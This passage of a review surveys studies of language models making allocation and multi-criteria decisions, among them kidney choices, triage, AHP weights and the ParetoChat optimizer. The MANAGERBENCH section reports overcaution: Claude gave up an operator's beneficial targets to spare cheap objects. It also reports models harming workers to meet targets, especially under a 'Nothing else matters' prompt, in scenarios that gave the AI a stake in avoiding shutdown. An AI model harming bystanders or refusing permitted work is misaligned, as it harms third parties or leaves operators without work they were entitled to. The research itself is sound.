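The prompt changed the balance between fairness and output. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence answers, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Promising rewards for equal allocations, or threatening penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models, while appeals to fairness as a norm or a value raised it by only 0.02 to 0.03. Threats raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 but cut its efficiency by about a quarter. The rule of giving work to whoever had received the least scored 0.959 on fairness, and no prompt brought any model close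 to that.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people. No one gained or lost from these allocations. Extra work may also be a burden rather than a benefit, so a council sharing out overtime would need to decide which it is before measuring fairness.

### Who should get the kidney?

Patients' interests conflict when donated organs are allocated, and people disagree about which facts should count. Official scores settle this in advance. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) instead asked nine models to choose between two patients for one kidney. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models, like most people, favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker. When the patients differed only in how many dependents they had, most people favoured the one with more, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

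The larger differences came from how models combined these facts. In a second test, patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People usually put age first, but some would pass over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

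These models were in effect using a strict priority ordering. Some people hold that a few considerations should come before all others, but different models gave absolute priority to different facts, so a hospital's choice of supplier would also determine which moral rule it applied.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested cases that had divided people in earlier research. The models put more weight than people did on how many years a patient would gain and how many hours they would work after the transplant, and less on waiting time and obesity. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically agreed on the choice and the models made the same one, so a test that used only these easy cases would have missed the disagreement.

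When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin-flip option, people used it across nearly all the cases, but the models rarely did. The results changed little when the coin flip was replaced with "I need more information" or with a statement that both patients deserved the kidney.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found nearly the opposite. In their scenario, one patient had damaged their health by smoking, drinking heavily or using drugs but had since stopped, and the other had no such history. People and models could choose either patient or leave it to chance. Among people, 67.6% chose the patient with no such history. Models chose that patient in only 9.4% of trials with reasoning switched on and 24.7% without it. Most models left it to chance almost every time.

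The wording of the option does not explain the difference, because the models still chose it when it said "flip a coin". Hosseini and colleagues point out that their two patients were otherwise identical and that they had removed any medical effect of the habit, so the only reason left to prefer one patient was that the other was partly to blame. In the earlier study, drinking could also have suggested a worse medical outcome. A model that treated drinking as a medical risk but not as a reason to punish could give both sets of answers. The two studies mostly used different models, though, so changes in training may also have contributed.

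The models' refusal to punish patients for past habits can be read as a moral view, one that many people hold, and their other answers support that reading. They rated the patient about as responsible for the habit as people did (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale), but rated deciding on that basis as more unfair (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people). In their written reasoning, most models that held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random acknowledged the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of equal treatment. Switching reasoning on did not bring the models' choices closer to people's. A doctor who saw only the responsibility rating might wrongly expect the model to favour the other patient.

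There were exceptions. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with it in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% of people.

The models' behaviour in *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) is harder to defend morally. Five models rated how urgently emergency patients needed care, and changing only the patient's gender changed each model's ratings more often than the 5% the study allowed for random variation. DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed in 12% of cases, and it underrated women's urgency about twice as often as men's. Another model leaned slightly the other way, so the models were not simply applying the same medical knowledge about how gender can affect a diagnosis. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) found that gender cues changed about 6% of seven models' decisions when values conflicted, and slightly more when the stakes were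 extreme. If the council found a similar effect with North and South, it could hide the districts' names from the model, but that wouldn't remove the influence of a moral view.

Training on human choices can change a model's priorities. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, then tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 58% of the choices before training and 77% after. A decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the patients, predicted 78% after training on the same data. Training also made the models flip the coin, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where people had made a choice, and they missed more than three quarters of the cases where people had flipped it.

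### When the operator's goal harms somebody else

A model that works for a company also has the company's interests to weigh. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of a manager with a target to meet, such as a higher crop yield. The models chose between an option that met the target but harmed some people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and one that missed the target but harmed nobody. In a control set, the harmful option damaged only cheap, replaceable objects.

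| Model | Avoided harming people | Met the target when only objects were at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 87.5% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 98.3% |

Claude looks almost perfect only if the control set is excluded. In that set, it also gave up the company's target in most cases to protect objects such as furniture, although Simhi and colleagues had made the benefit clearly larger than the damage. This is a mistake under almost any weights, and it suggests that Claude was avoiding whatever the prompt described as harm, regardless of who or what suffered it.

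GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B readily chose options that met the target but harmed people, even though they rated those options as harmful. On a scale where 1 means that the option that met the target was much more harmful to people and 4 is neutral, the average rating for cases involving harm to people was 2.14 from human raters, 2.49 from GPT-4o and 1.07 from Qwen. Qwen usually chose the harmful option despite rating it as more harmful than people did.

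Simhi and colleagues count every choice to harm people as a failure. This gives safety strict priority, which not everyone would accept when the harm is slight and the benefit is large. They varied the size of both the harm and the benefit, and every model chose harm less often when 15% of people would suffer instead of 5%. GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen chose harm more often when the operational benefit was 50% instead of 10%, while GPT-5 and Claude hardly responded to that change. The scenarios also gave the AI system a stake of its own, such as avoiding being switched off, so the choices don't isolate how much weight each model gave the company's interest.

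Adding the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" cut Gemini's rate of avoiding harm to people from 56.0% to 0.7%, and GPT-4o's from 44.1% to 9.5%. GPT-5's and Claude's rates fell much less, to 76.4% and 89.6%. The instruction gives the workers no weight, so Gemini was following the stated weights almost perfectly. GPT-5 and Claude mostly did not follow them, which made them less faithful to the operator but safer for everyone else. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently.

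### One set of weights in many places

If many hospitals use the same model, any unusual weight it gives to age affects patients at all of them, whereas one doctor's unusual view about age affects only patients at that doctor's hospital. Suppose five hospitals each have their own panel, and each panel independently has a 20% chance of accepting a particular patient for a scarce treatment. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If all five instead use the same model, and it always ranks patients by age before anything else, an older patient rejected at one hospital in favour of a younger one can expect the same result at the other four.

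Panel members do disagree in this way. In the first kidney test, 17.3% of people's answers went against the most common human answer, while the models departed from their own most common answers only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Asking the same model again is therefore a poor substitute for asking another doctor. Han and colleagues warn that if many systems inherit one strict rule about fairness, they may refuse the same allocations everywhere. The researchers also trained two models on people's judgments. One mostly learned to give the majority's answer, which would still leave out everyone who disagreed.

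Even a small bias also affects many people when a model makes many decisions. If *EQUITRIAGE*'s ratio covers every case in which DeepSeek-V3.1's rating changed, then out of 100,000 women, the model would rate about 8,200 as less urgent than otherwise identical men and about 3,800 as more urgent. A nurse who saw 20 patients a day would have little chance of noticing this imbalance.

Uniform rules aren't always harmful. If every hospital used a model that chose at random between equally needy patients, a patient who lost at one hospital would still have an even chance at the next. Official organ scores also apply the same weights across a country, but those weights are public, so the Lung Transplant Foundation could object to the points that OPTN moved to efficiency. A patient whom DeepSeek passed over for being 70 might never learn that age was the reason.

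## Does a model choose better directly or through a formula?

Suppose the council has chosen a model but not how to use it. It could describe the clinic plans and ask the model for the best one, or ask the model for weights and have a program score the plans. Most of the experiments so far tested only one of these uses, so they don't show which would bring the council closer to what it wants. A few studies have tested both and compared the results with human choices.

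### A scoring program against a tournament

*LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest comparison. A user describes what they want in ordinary words, and the model must find the best item on a list that may be too long for it to read.

In the formula method, the model reads the description and proposes a weight for each numerical attribute. A program rescales every attribute to run from 0 to 1, computes a weighted sum for every item and finds the winner. The model then reads the winner's full details, including any text, criticizes the choice and revises the weights. This cycle repeats until the model has used 25 calls.

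In the tournament, a program draws 32 items at random and the model picks the best one, with no score calculated. After 24 such rounds, the model chooses among the 24 winners in the same way.

Jovine and colleagues tried both methods on two sets of flights, a set of headphones from Amazon, and 4,938 university exam schedules. The schedules came from an optimization algorithm and were all Pareto-optimal. For each task, one person with experience making such choices wrote the description and then ranked the items they liked best.

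| Task | Items | Items the person ranked | Chance that a random item is ranked | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam schedules | 4,938 | 11 | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 1.8% | 0.25% |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 19.5% | 5.5% |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 5.6% | 33.6% |

Concordance measures how often a weighted sum with random weights picks something the person likes. Jovine and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of weights between −1 and 1 and counted how often the winning item was on the person's list.

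A method's score is the position of its chosen item in the person's ranking, divided by the number of items. All unranked items share the average of the remaining positions. For the exam schedules, the person's favourite scores 0.0002, the eleventh choice scores 0.0022, and every other schedule scores 0.50. The score therefore depends almost entirely on whether a method chose one of the eleven ranked schedules rather than on which one it chose.

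The first baseline picked at random, the second gave every numerical attribute equal weight, and the third had the model rank the whole list in a single call. For the fourth, four other people read the description, sorted and filtered the items, and named their favourites. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each automatic method that involved chance ran 40 times.

Both methods tended to beat the three automatic baselines. The formula did significantly better than everything else where concordance was high, but could fall behind where it was low. The tournament performed more evenly across tasks. Ranking the whole list in one call did worse than either method, which fits the evidence that long lists overload models. The four people varied most. The best of them came very close to the original person's favourites, but many chose items not on that person's list.

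### Requests that a weighted sum cannot express

The traveller from Chicago would accept a Friday flight after 12:30 pm, preferably after 3:30 pm, or a Saturday flight as early as possible. A single weight on departure time cannot express this, because it favours either later flights on both days or earlier flights on both days. The traveller also refused to pay more than $400. A weighted sum cannot enforce this limit, because a good enough timetable can make up for a price of $450.

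The headphones had similar problems. The student wanted a pair heavy enough to feel durable but light enough to wear for hours, so the ideal weight was in the middle. The battery had to last at least 30 hours. The data also recorded the type of headphone as a number, with 6 for over-ear. Unless 6 is the highest or lowest code, no weight the formula gives that number can favour over-ear headphones over every other type. This last problem comes from how the data was coded rather than from the student's preferences, and a yes-or-no column for over-ear would fix it.

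To test this explanation, Jovine and colleagues wrote a softer request for headphones, without strict requirements. Concordance rose from 5.5% to 24.4%, and the formula did significantly better, while the tournament did about as well as before. But the requests also differed in their preferences. The strict one included preferences for cheaper headphones and a balanced weight, whereas in the soft one price didn't matter and heavier was better. The formula may have improved as much because of these simpler preferences as because of the lack of strict requirements.

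Low concordance also doesn't rule out a formula that works. The exam request defines 11 measures, and lower is better on all of them. A random weight has an even chance of having the wrong sign, so only about one random formula in 2,048, or about 5 of the 10,000, would get all 11 signs right. A model that has read the request should rarely get a sign wrong.

The registrar's request was almost a program. It allowed at most one exam conflict, listed in order which clusters of exams to minimize, and used the remaining measures to break ties. A program could discard the schedules that break the limit and sort the rest. A weighted sum could also follow the order of priorities if the weights were far enough apart. For example, if the second measure never exceeds 999, giving the first a weight of 1,000 and the second a weight of 1 makes a one-point difference in the first outweigh any difference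 in the second.

The formula method in this experiment was therefore weaker than what the council could use. It applied weights to every item without first removing those that broke a limit, the step that Siraj and Barbati put first. Jovine and colleagues suggest trying richer formulas and combinations with structured optimization. Until someone does, the result shows only that a plain weighted sum poorly represents a request with many limits, not that direct judgment beats formulas on complicated requests.

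### What the tournament misses

The tournament has a different handicap, because the model never sees most of a long list. With 24 random batches of 32, the chance that the registrar's favourite schedule appears at all is

1 − (1 − 32/4,938)<sup>24</sup> ≈ 14%.

The chance that at least one of the registrar's eleven schedules appears is higher, at about 82%. But the scoring program checks all 4,938 schedules every time the model changes a weight.

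Smaller batches should have made this much worse, since with batches of two, the chance of seeing any of the eleven falls to about 10%. Yet Jovine and colleagues found that batch size made little difference on the exam schedules. If they kept the number of rounds the same, the model must usually have passed over the registrar's favourites even when they were in the batch. They suggest a similar explanation, that the models struggle to apply hard limits and uneven tradeoffs reliably. A user can include such limits and tradeoffs in a request for direct judgment, but a model may still fail to follow them.

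They also removed the user's request from the prompt, leaving only the model's role and the attribute definitions. Llama's tournament choices got worse on all four tasks. Most of Gemini's results stayed about the same, so much of its success may have come from sensible guesses about what anyone would want. Such guesses would be less useful to a council with unusual priorities.

The human evidence is very limited. Repeating a method 40 times shows how much the model varies, but all the runs on a task are scored against one person's ranking, and that person ranked only a handful of items. A schedule that the registrar never noticed counts as a miss, even if the registrar would have preferred it.

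### Telling a model to use AHP

Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, compared ordinary answers with answers that followed AHP, which gets weights from pairwise comparisons. They built LEGAL-AHP, a test of 60 legal questions with known answers, 15 from each of four sets.

In the simplest version, one prompt told the model to name the criteria, compare them, score the possible answers and pick a winner. Another version spread these steps over three turns. Two more divided the work among several copies of the model, with roles fixed by the researchers in one and created by a coordinating model in the other.

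| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 73.3% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| AHP in one prompt | 78.3% | 63.3% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| AHP in three turns | 70.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| AHP, fixed roles | 61.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% | 36.7% |
| AHP, roles created by a model | 81.7% | 65.0% | not run | not run |

GPT-4o-mini produced the two highest figures, but those were the only two of the 14 AHP results that beat the same model's ordinary answers. The three smaller models did worse with every version of AHP.

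The models were prompted to calculate the scores themselves instead of leaving the arithmetic to a program, so none of these versions is fully a model-set formula. A small model could choose reasonable weights but get the wrong answer by adding them up incorrectly. The drop to 43.3% therefore doesn't show that weights from Llama or Mistral would make choices worse if a spreadsheet calculated the scores.

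The gains are also small in absolute terms. On 60 questions, the rise from 73.3% to 81.7% is 5 more correct answers. In the most favourable case, AHP corrected five answers and spoiled none. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, all five would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or about 6%. The evidence would be weaker if AHP spoiled any answers. This rise is also the best of 14 results, which makes it more likely to be due to luck.

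All of the net gain came from one set of questions, in which the model had to identify which part of a judgment a paragraph belonged to, such as the facts or the ruling. GPT-4o-mini's score on that set rose from 7 to 12 out of 15, with no net gain across the other three sets.

Sorting paragraphs involves little if any tradeoff. Another set of questions is about whether the sale of a microwave falls under the American commercial code or the common law, and another is about what kind of trademark "Salt" would be for packets of salt. These questions have right answers, and the criteria are clues to them, as in the studies of experts and formulas that Meehl collected. LEGAL-AHP therefore provides little evidence about how to divide clinics.

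Han and colleagues also had law students answer the same questions by AHP, which gave them a human standard. Working in pairs, the students produced 20 sets of annotations, but the researchers discarded 12 because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini matched the students' final answers 80.0% of the time with AHP in a single prompt, but 69.3% with the version that had done best against the official answers. The researchers didn't compare the model's ordinary answers with the students', so it's unclear whether AHP brought the model closer to them.

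Better criteria also did not guarantee better decisions. For GPT-4o-mini, another model most often judged the three-turn version's criteria to be closest to the students', but that version was less accurate than ordinary answers.

The researchers also tried AHP on two well-known university rankings, asking models to put each ranking's top ten in order. On the QS ranking, GPT-4o-mini's Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) rose from 37.8% to 42.2% with AHP. Ten universities make 45 pairs, so this increase amounts to one more correct pair. On the U.S. News ranking, Qwen got five more pairs right with AHP, and GPT-4o-mini got two fewer.

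### When the answer key is a formula

A supplier study appears to show more directly that weights help. Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, had models rate suppliers as good, fair, average or poor based on delivery, profit margin, shipping mode and market. One prompt included weights, including 56.5% for profit margin and 26.2% for delivery, and the other left them out. Adding a few worked examples improved the ratings with both prompts, but more with the one that included weights.

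The weights came from AHP combined with a scoring method for vague categories, and the same procedure produced the ratings that counted as correct. The prompt with weights therefore included part of the information used to produce the correct ratings. The improvement shows that the models could make some use of the weights, but it can't show that the weights led to better judgments of suppliers.

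Some of the weights are odd. Late delivery has an overall weight of 7.46%, while on-time delivery has 4.45%. If a supplier earns the weight of its delivery category, a late supplier scores about three points more than a punctual one. A model that ignored the weights and marked the late supplier down would lose accuracy in this test, though most buyers would agree with that judgment.

The study's best results came from training three small models on 500 examples, after which they scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on the supplier task. If a formula produced the examples, a short program using that formula would get them all right without training. The other two tasks, rating air quality and customer satisfaction, used ratings from outside the study. Training also raised scores on those tasks, but the comparison with and without weights used only the supplier task.

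### Rating one criterion at a time

If the council uses a formula, a model may still have to rate each plan on each criterion. It could rate a plan on all the criteria at once, which takes less compute, or on each criterion in a separate question. Separate questions might prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the ratings on others.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared choosing directly with choosing through a formula, using GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models made 5,003 ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated. Nine sets of texts and three models gave 27 comparisons. The two approaches came within 5 points of each other in 16 comparisons and differed clearly in 4. The other 7 were inconclusive.

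Presenting all the criteria together helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised Luna's accuracy on learners' essays from 14% to 20% and Gemini's from 30% to 36%, but lowered Luna's accuracy on answers to everyday questions by 5.3 points and Gemini's on assistant replies by 4.5. Asking about each criterion separately cost about 1.8 times as much with both models and brought no reliable benefit. Neither approach combined the ratings into one score, so these results are evidence about the ratings that go into a formula, not about the formula itself.

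The models rarely gave high ratings, which was a larger problem than the choice between the two approaches. On the essays, people placed 36.3% of their ratings in the top two levels, but none of the three models placed more than 4.2% there when it rated the criteria separately. Rating every plan one point too low wouldn't change how a weighted sum ranks them, because every total would fall by the same amount, but rarely giving high ratings makes the best plans look alike.

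Once the ratings are fixed, the weights may matter little for judging quality. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept a model's ratings the same, changed only how a program weighted and grouped them, and found no consistent improvement. As with Dawes's equal weights, the likely reason is that the measured qualities tend to be correlated, unlike the benefits to North and South.

### Which life would you prefer?

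Some of the strongest evidence for direct judgment comes from an experiment by Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026). *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* asked people which of two lives they would prefer for themselves, each described in a story of several paragraphs. One choice might be between a folk musician who never married and a pastor who earned more and lived longer. The researchers used 28 basic stories and randomly varied income, age at death, year of birth, hardship at work and good health. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population, and gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs before publishing any results.

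Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time (correlation 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately (0.33) and 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because people are noisy. When the same person saw the same pair four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer as if at random about 30% of the time. On an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one of the lives, but noise reduces its share of the answers to 71%. If every pair were like that, two people would agree

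0.71<sup>2</sup> + 0.29<sup>2</sup> ≈ 59%

of the time, while someone who always named the more popular life would agree with 71% of people. A model that knows the majority view can therefore beat a typical person at this task without knowing anything about the individual.

GPT-5.4 seems to predict the majority view well. It identified the life most people preferred in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered at once and 92% when it reasoned first, though each estimate has a standard error of about 12 points. Giving it the person's age, sex and family situation, or adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes, did not meaningfully improve its predictions.

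To work out what people valued, the researchers fitted a weighted sum to the human choices, with a value for each basic story and weights for the attributes they had varied. They did not plan to compare this formula with the model, but their results allow it. The formula explained about 20% of the variation in people's choices, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45, while GPT-5.4's best correlation was 0.36. Any method that gives everyone the same answer can explain at most about 22% of the variation, because two people's choices have a correlation of only 0.22, so the formula is close to that limit.

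The comparison favours the formula in three ways. The researchers fitted it to the same choices it then explained, although this matters little with so many choices and so few weights. It also produces a graded score, which can correlate more strongly than a choice between two lives. Most importantly, it needed thousands of human choices about 28 familiar stories and would have no value to assign to a 29th, whereas GPT-5.4 needed no human choices and could read any story. If the council has a large record of its residents' choices among similar plans, a formula fitted to that record is probably the better guide. If it has no such record, a model may be a reasonable substitute.

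Reasoning improved GPT-5.4's predictions but made some of its exchange rates worse. Measured against income, the model valued a longer life 44% more than people did when it answered at once, and 126% more when it reasoned. Its weight on hardship at work went from 32% below people's to 75% above. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning may draw attention to the most striking parts of a story, which helps in choosing between two lives but not in judging how much income a year of life is worth. A council that wanted weights from the model might do better with its quick answers, at least for values like these.

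The experiment also asked people about their own lives, so it didn't measure whether someone who would accept a shorter life for a higher income thinks another person should have to make the same trade.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would give both methods the same facts and the same list of items. In LISTEN, the model read product descriptions during the tournament that the formula could not score, and the formula scored items that never entered the tournament. A fairer design would use a short list that the model can read in full, and would give the formula ratings of anything in the descriptions that matters. A program would then apply the formula's limits first and its weights second.

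A comparison is also unfair if the two methods are tested on different problems. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked models to state weights for scheduling clinic appointments and to choose directly between plans for an emergency department. The stated weights responded sensibly to conditions at the clinic. The direct choices depended largely on which plan came first, and the plans' waiting times and opening hours helped predict new choices in only two of six combinations of model and role. These results don't establish that direct judgment is worse, because the emergency department might have been the harder problem and there were no human choices to compare with either set of answers.

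Agreement between models cannot replace those human choices. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the instructions for judging summaries made several models agree more with one another but had no detectable effect on their agreement with experts. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on seven of their nine sets of texts, the models agreed with one another more than with people.

The human choices must also come from people whose answers were not used to set the weights or write the prompts. Some of those people should face the same choices twice. If they give the same answer only 74% of the time, as in the life-story experiment, no method can match every answer, and a score of 70% may be excellent. Each option should be better on some objectives and worse on others, because a test full of dominated plans would inflate both methods' scores. When Pan and colleagues used people's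 own ratings, a rule that decided only cases of dominance disagreed with those people's verdicts 0.9% of the time. The disagreement was 3.9% in the additional cases decided by adding an assumption about tradeoffs.

Such a test would need far more than 60 questions. Suppose the two methods give different answers to a fifth of the questions, and one is right 5 percentage points more often than the other. A study would need about 600 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

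It would also need newer models than Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini, which all date from 2024 or 2025. Models that calculate more reliably and handle long lists better should make better direct choices. But they should also propose better weights and write the limits into a program correctly, so it is hard to guess which method would gain more.

For the clinics, the human judgments would have to come from both districts. If they came from a single expert who lives in North, a method might match that expert's ranking perfectly only by reproducing a bias toward North.

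## Can a model help people set up the formula?

The council may want a formula to choose the clinic plan but find the formula tedious to build. Somebody has to list the criteria, look up the facts, turn the councillors' wishes into weights or limits, run the program, explain the result, and change the settings when people object. A language model can help with all of these steps, but a mistake at any of them affects the answer even if the arithmetic is correct.

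### Listing the criteria

Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, worked through a whole decision with ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3, posing as a buyer in Slovenia with up to €35,000 to spend on an electric car. They followed DEX, a method they have used for decades, which rates options in words such as "good" or "poor" and combines the ratings with tables of rules instead of weights. The test was exploratory. They did not repeat prompts systematically, and they judged the answers themselves.

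Both chatbots quickly produced long, organized lists of criteria. ChatGPT arranged its list into a tree with 29 specific attributes, from boot volume to battery origin, under 20 broader headings. Bohanec and colleagues consider this the most valuable help models give and think it can save days or even weeks of work.

A long list of criteria makes double counting easy. ChatGPT's tree has three attributes under charging, and two of them, peak charging power and the time to charge from 10% to 80%, largely measure the same thing. A missing criterion is harder to notice. A model might well suggest travel time and staffing as criteria for a clinic, but it can't take into account that South has no doctor unless somebody mentions this or the model finds a record of it.

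*Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes the criteria from documents instead. A program splits the documents into paragraphs and groups those with similar meanings, and a model names each group as a criterion. People can then check a criterion against the paragraphs it came from. But a subject the documents barely mention may never get its own group.

They tested this on six tasks, each ranking 20 films, hotels or beers, and scored how well the top five matched known quality levels (1 is perfect). Their method beat two other ways of using models for AHP in five of the six tasks. For family hotels it scored 0.974, and the better of the other two scored 0.950. In a separate test on the same hotel task, the full method scored 0.993, and 0.986 without the paragraph groups. The full method's score differed by 0.019 between the two tests, more than the 0.007 the groups appeared to add, so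 their benefit is uncertain.

### Collecting the facts

Bohanec and colleagues also found the chatbots very good at looking up real cars, with prices and specifications. This worked best once the criteria were fixed, because the criteria specified which data to find. But the data was often out of date, even when newer sources existed. If a model used last year's price of 7 million for plan B when the builder now wanted 9 million, the program could recommend a plan the council couldn't afford.

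*LAPPI* (2025), a tool that can plan trips, takes travel times from Google Maps. The model scores how well each place suits the user and estimates how long a visit takes. The score is a judgment about the user's taste, but the length of a visit is a fact that the model may get wrong. If it allows one hour for a museum that takes three, the solver will return a plan the user can't follow. Labeling every number as looked up, estimated or a matter of preference would help people know which ones to check and how.

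### Weights from a model

If nobody offers weights, a model can propose some. *Large language models as virtual experts?* (Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues, 2026) compared the AHP weights that six models and ten regional experts gave to 14 criteria for siting solar power plants. With the best setup, the models' weights correlated at 0.84 with the experts' consensus, close to the usual agreement between experts. But the models consistently gave less weight than the experts to terrain and more to infrastructure connections.

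Even with a higher correlation, a model's weights can reverse the experts' choice between two sites. Suppose the experts give sunlight a weight of 0.25, terrain 0.15 and grid access 0.10, and divide the other 0.50 equally among 11 criteria. A model that swaps the weights for terrain and grid access still has a correlation of 0.95 with the experts. But if two sites differ only on those two criteria, with one ahead on terrain and the other equally far ahead on grid access, the experts' weights select the first site and the model's weights select the second.

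Wu and colleagues have several copies of a model compare the criteria in pairs, and a program finds the weights that best fit the average answers. Another copy acts as leader and can add conditions in words, such as "Safety should be significantly more important than Cost". The program turns such a condition into an inequality, for example

*w*<sub>safety</sub> ≥ 3*w*<sub>cost</sub>.

The sentence does not contain the number 3, so a person should check it.

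The final comparisons always passed AHP's consistency check, even with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. When a single copy of Llama supplied the comparisons directly, 71% passed, and when several copies debated them, none did. But the program derives the final comparisons from the fitted weights, so they are almost guaranteed to agree with one another. If the council gave the circular answers from the AHP example and the leader added no condition, the program would replace them with comparisons based on three equal weights, and the consistency ratio would fall from 0.48 to a perfect zero. The final ratio would not show the council that its answers had been circular, so the council should also look at the ratio from before the repair.

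### "Do not neglect South"

A councillor may find it easier to tell the model "Do not neglect South" than to choose a weight. The model could turn this instruction into a minimum benefit of 4 for South, the same limit that selected B under the epsilon-constraint method. It could also turn it into a modest extra weight, say 0.55 for South and 0.45 for North. A then scores 0.45 × 9 + 0.55 × 2 = 5.15 and B scores 5, so these weights select A.

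If the model reports only that it gave South extra consideration and chose A, the councillor may assume that it followed the instruction. If it also reports the weights, the absence of a minimum, and South's benefit of 2, a councillor who wanted a minimum can see the mistake and correct it. The weights alone may not be enough, since few people know whether 0.55 is a lot. The program could add that the choice changes to B once South's weight passes 4/7 (about 0.57). The councillor would then know that a slightly stronger reading of the instruction would change the result.

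Gökhan Ceyhan, of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, designed *ParetoChat* to show such settings. It uses several agents, which all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro in Ceyhan's tests. One agent classifies each message as a request for a new solution, a comment on an earlier one or a request for a summary. Another chooses a scalarization that the solver supports and sets its weights, priorities, target levels or limits. A conventional solver then solves the resulting problem, and another agent presents the solution and the method used to find it. Users can't change the underlying problem through the chat.

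The table summarizes a published conversation about the cost and average time of deliveries.

| Request | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the two objectives equally | Equal weights | €9,000, 36 minutes |
| Get the time down to around 30 minutes | Target level of 30 minutes | €25,000, 34 minutes |
| Find something in between, because the cost rose too much | Equal weights, with limits set by the first two results | €14,000, 35 minutes |

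A 30-minute option was available for €100,000, but the tool did not show it. Ceyhan attributes this to the user's earlier request for balance. That is a reasonable guess, but a user who needed 30 minutes might have concluded that 34 minutes was the fastest available.

On real courier data, the tool made a clearer mistake. The user had 449 orders to assign and asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. The tool gave delivery delay a weight of 0.8 and each of the other two objectives 0.1, and found a plan with 288 minutes of delay and 633 minutes of travel to pick-up points. The user asked for less delay and got the same plan. After a third request, the tool raised the weight to 0.9 and found a plan with 285 minutes of delay and 668 minutes of travel.

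If the weights apply directly to minutes, the first attempt fell short because it scored the second plan below the first. Moving to the second plan saves 3 minutes of delay, which gains 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 points, but adds 35 minutes of travel, which loses 35 × 0.1 = 3.5 points. With the new weights, the move gains 2.7 points and loses 1.75. Even with the new weights, other objectives can outweigh a small reduction in delay, whereas the user wanted delay to come first.

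The tool used a strict priority ordering only when the user asked for the lexicographic method by name. An operations manager who didn't know the term might have given up. The new plan had the same 285 minutes of delay and 668 minutes of travel as the previous one, but 10 minutes of pick-up delay instead of 4, so the previous plan dominated it. The tool had translated the request correctly this time, but the company's solver does not guarantee the best solution. Checking each new plan against the earlier ones would catch such cases, but the tool doesn't do this automatically.

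### Testing the conversations

Ceyhan also compared *ParetoChat* with two established methods from DESDEO, an open-source optimization package. In the reference-point method, the user names target levels for the objectives. In NIMBUS, the user looks at a solution and says which objectives should improve, stay the same or get worse. Another Gemini agent played the user. It could not read its own value function, but it could get a score for any solution it had seen.

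Most of the tests were knapsack problems in which each item contributed to several objectives. Ceyhan's tool used Gurobi for the calculations. The table shows the average shortfall from the best Pareto-optimal solution, as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst Pareto-optimal solutions. Each figure averages 30 runs.

| Objectives | Hidden values | ParetoChat | Reference point | NIMBUS |
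|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weighted sum | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | Weighted sum | 4.2% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| 4 | Weighted sum | 6.5% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
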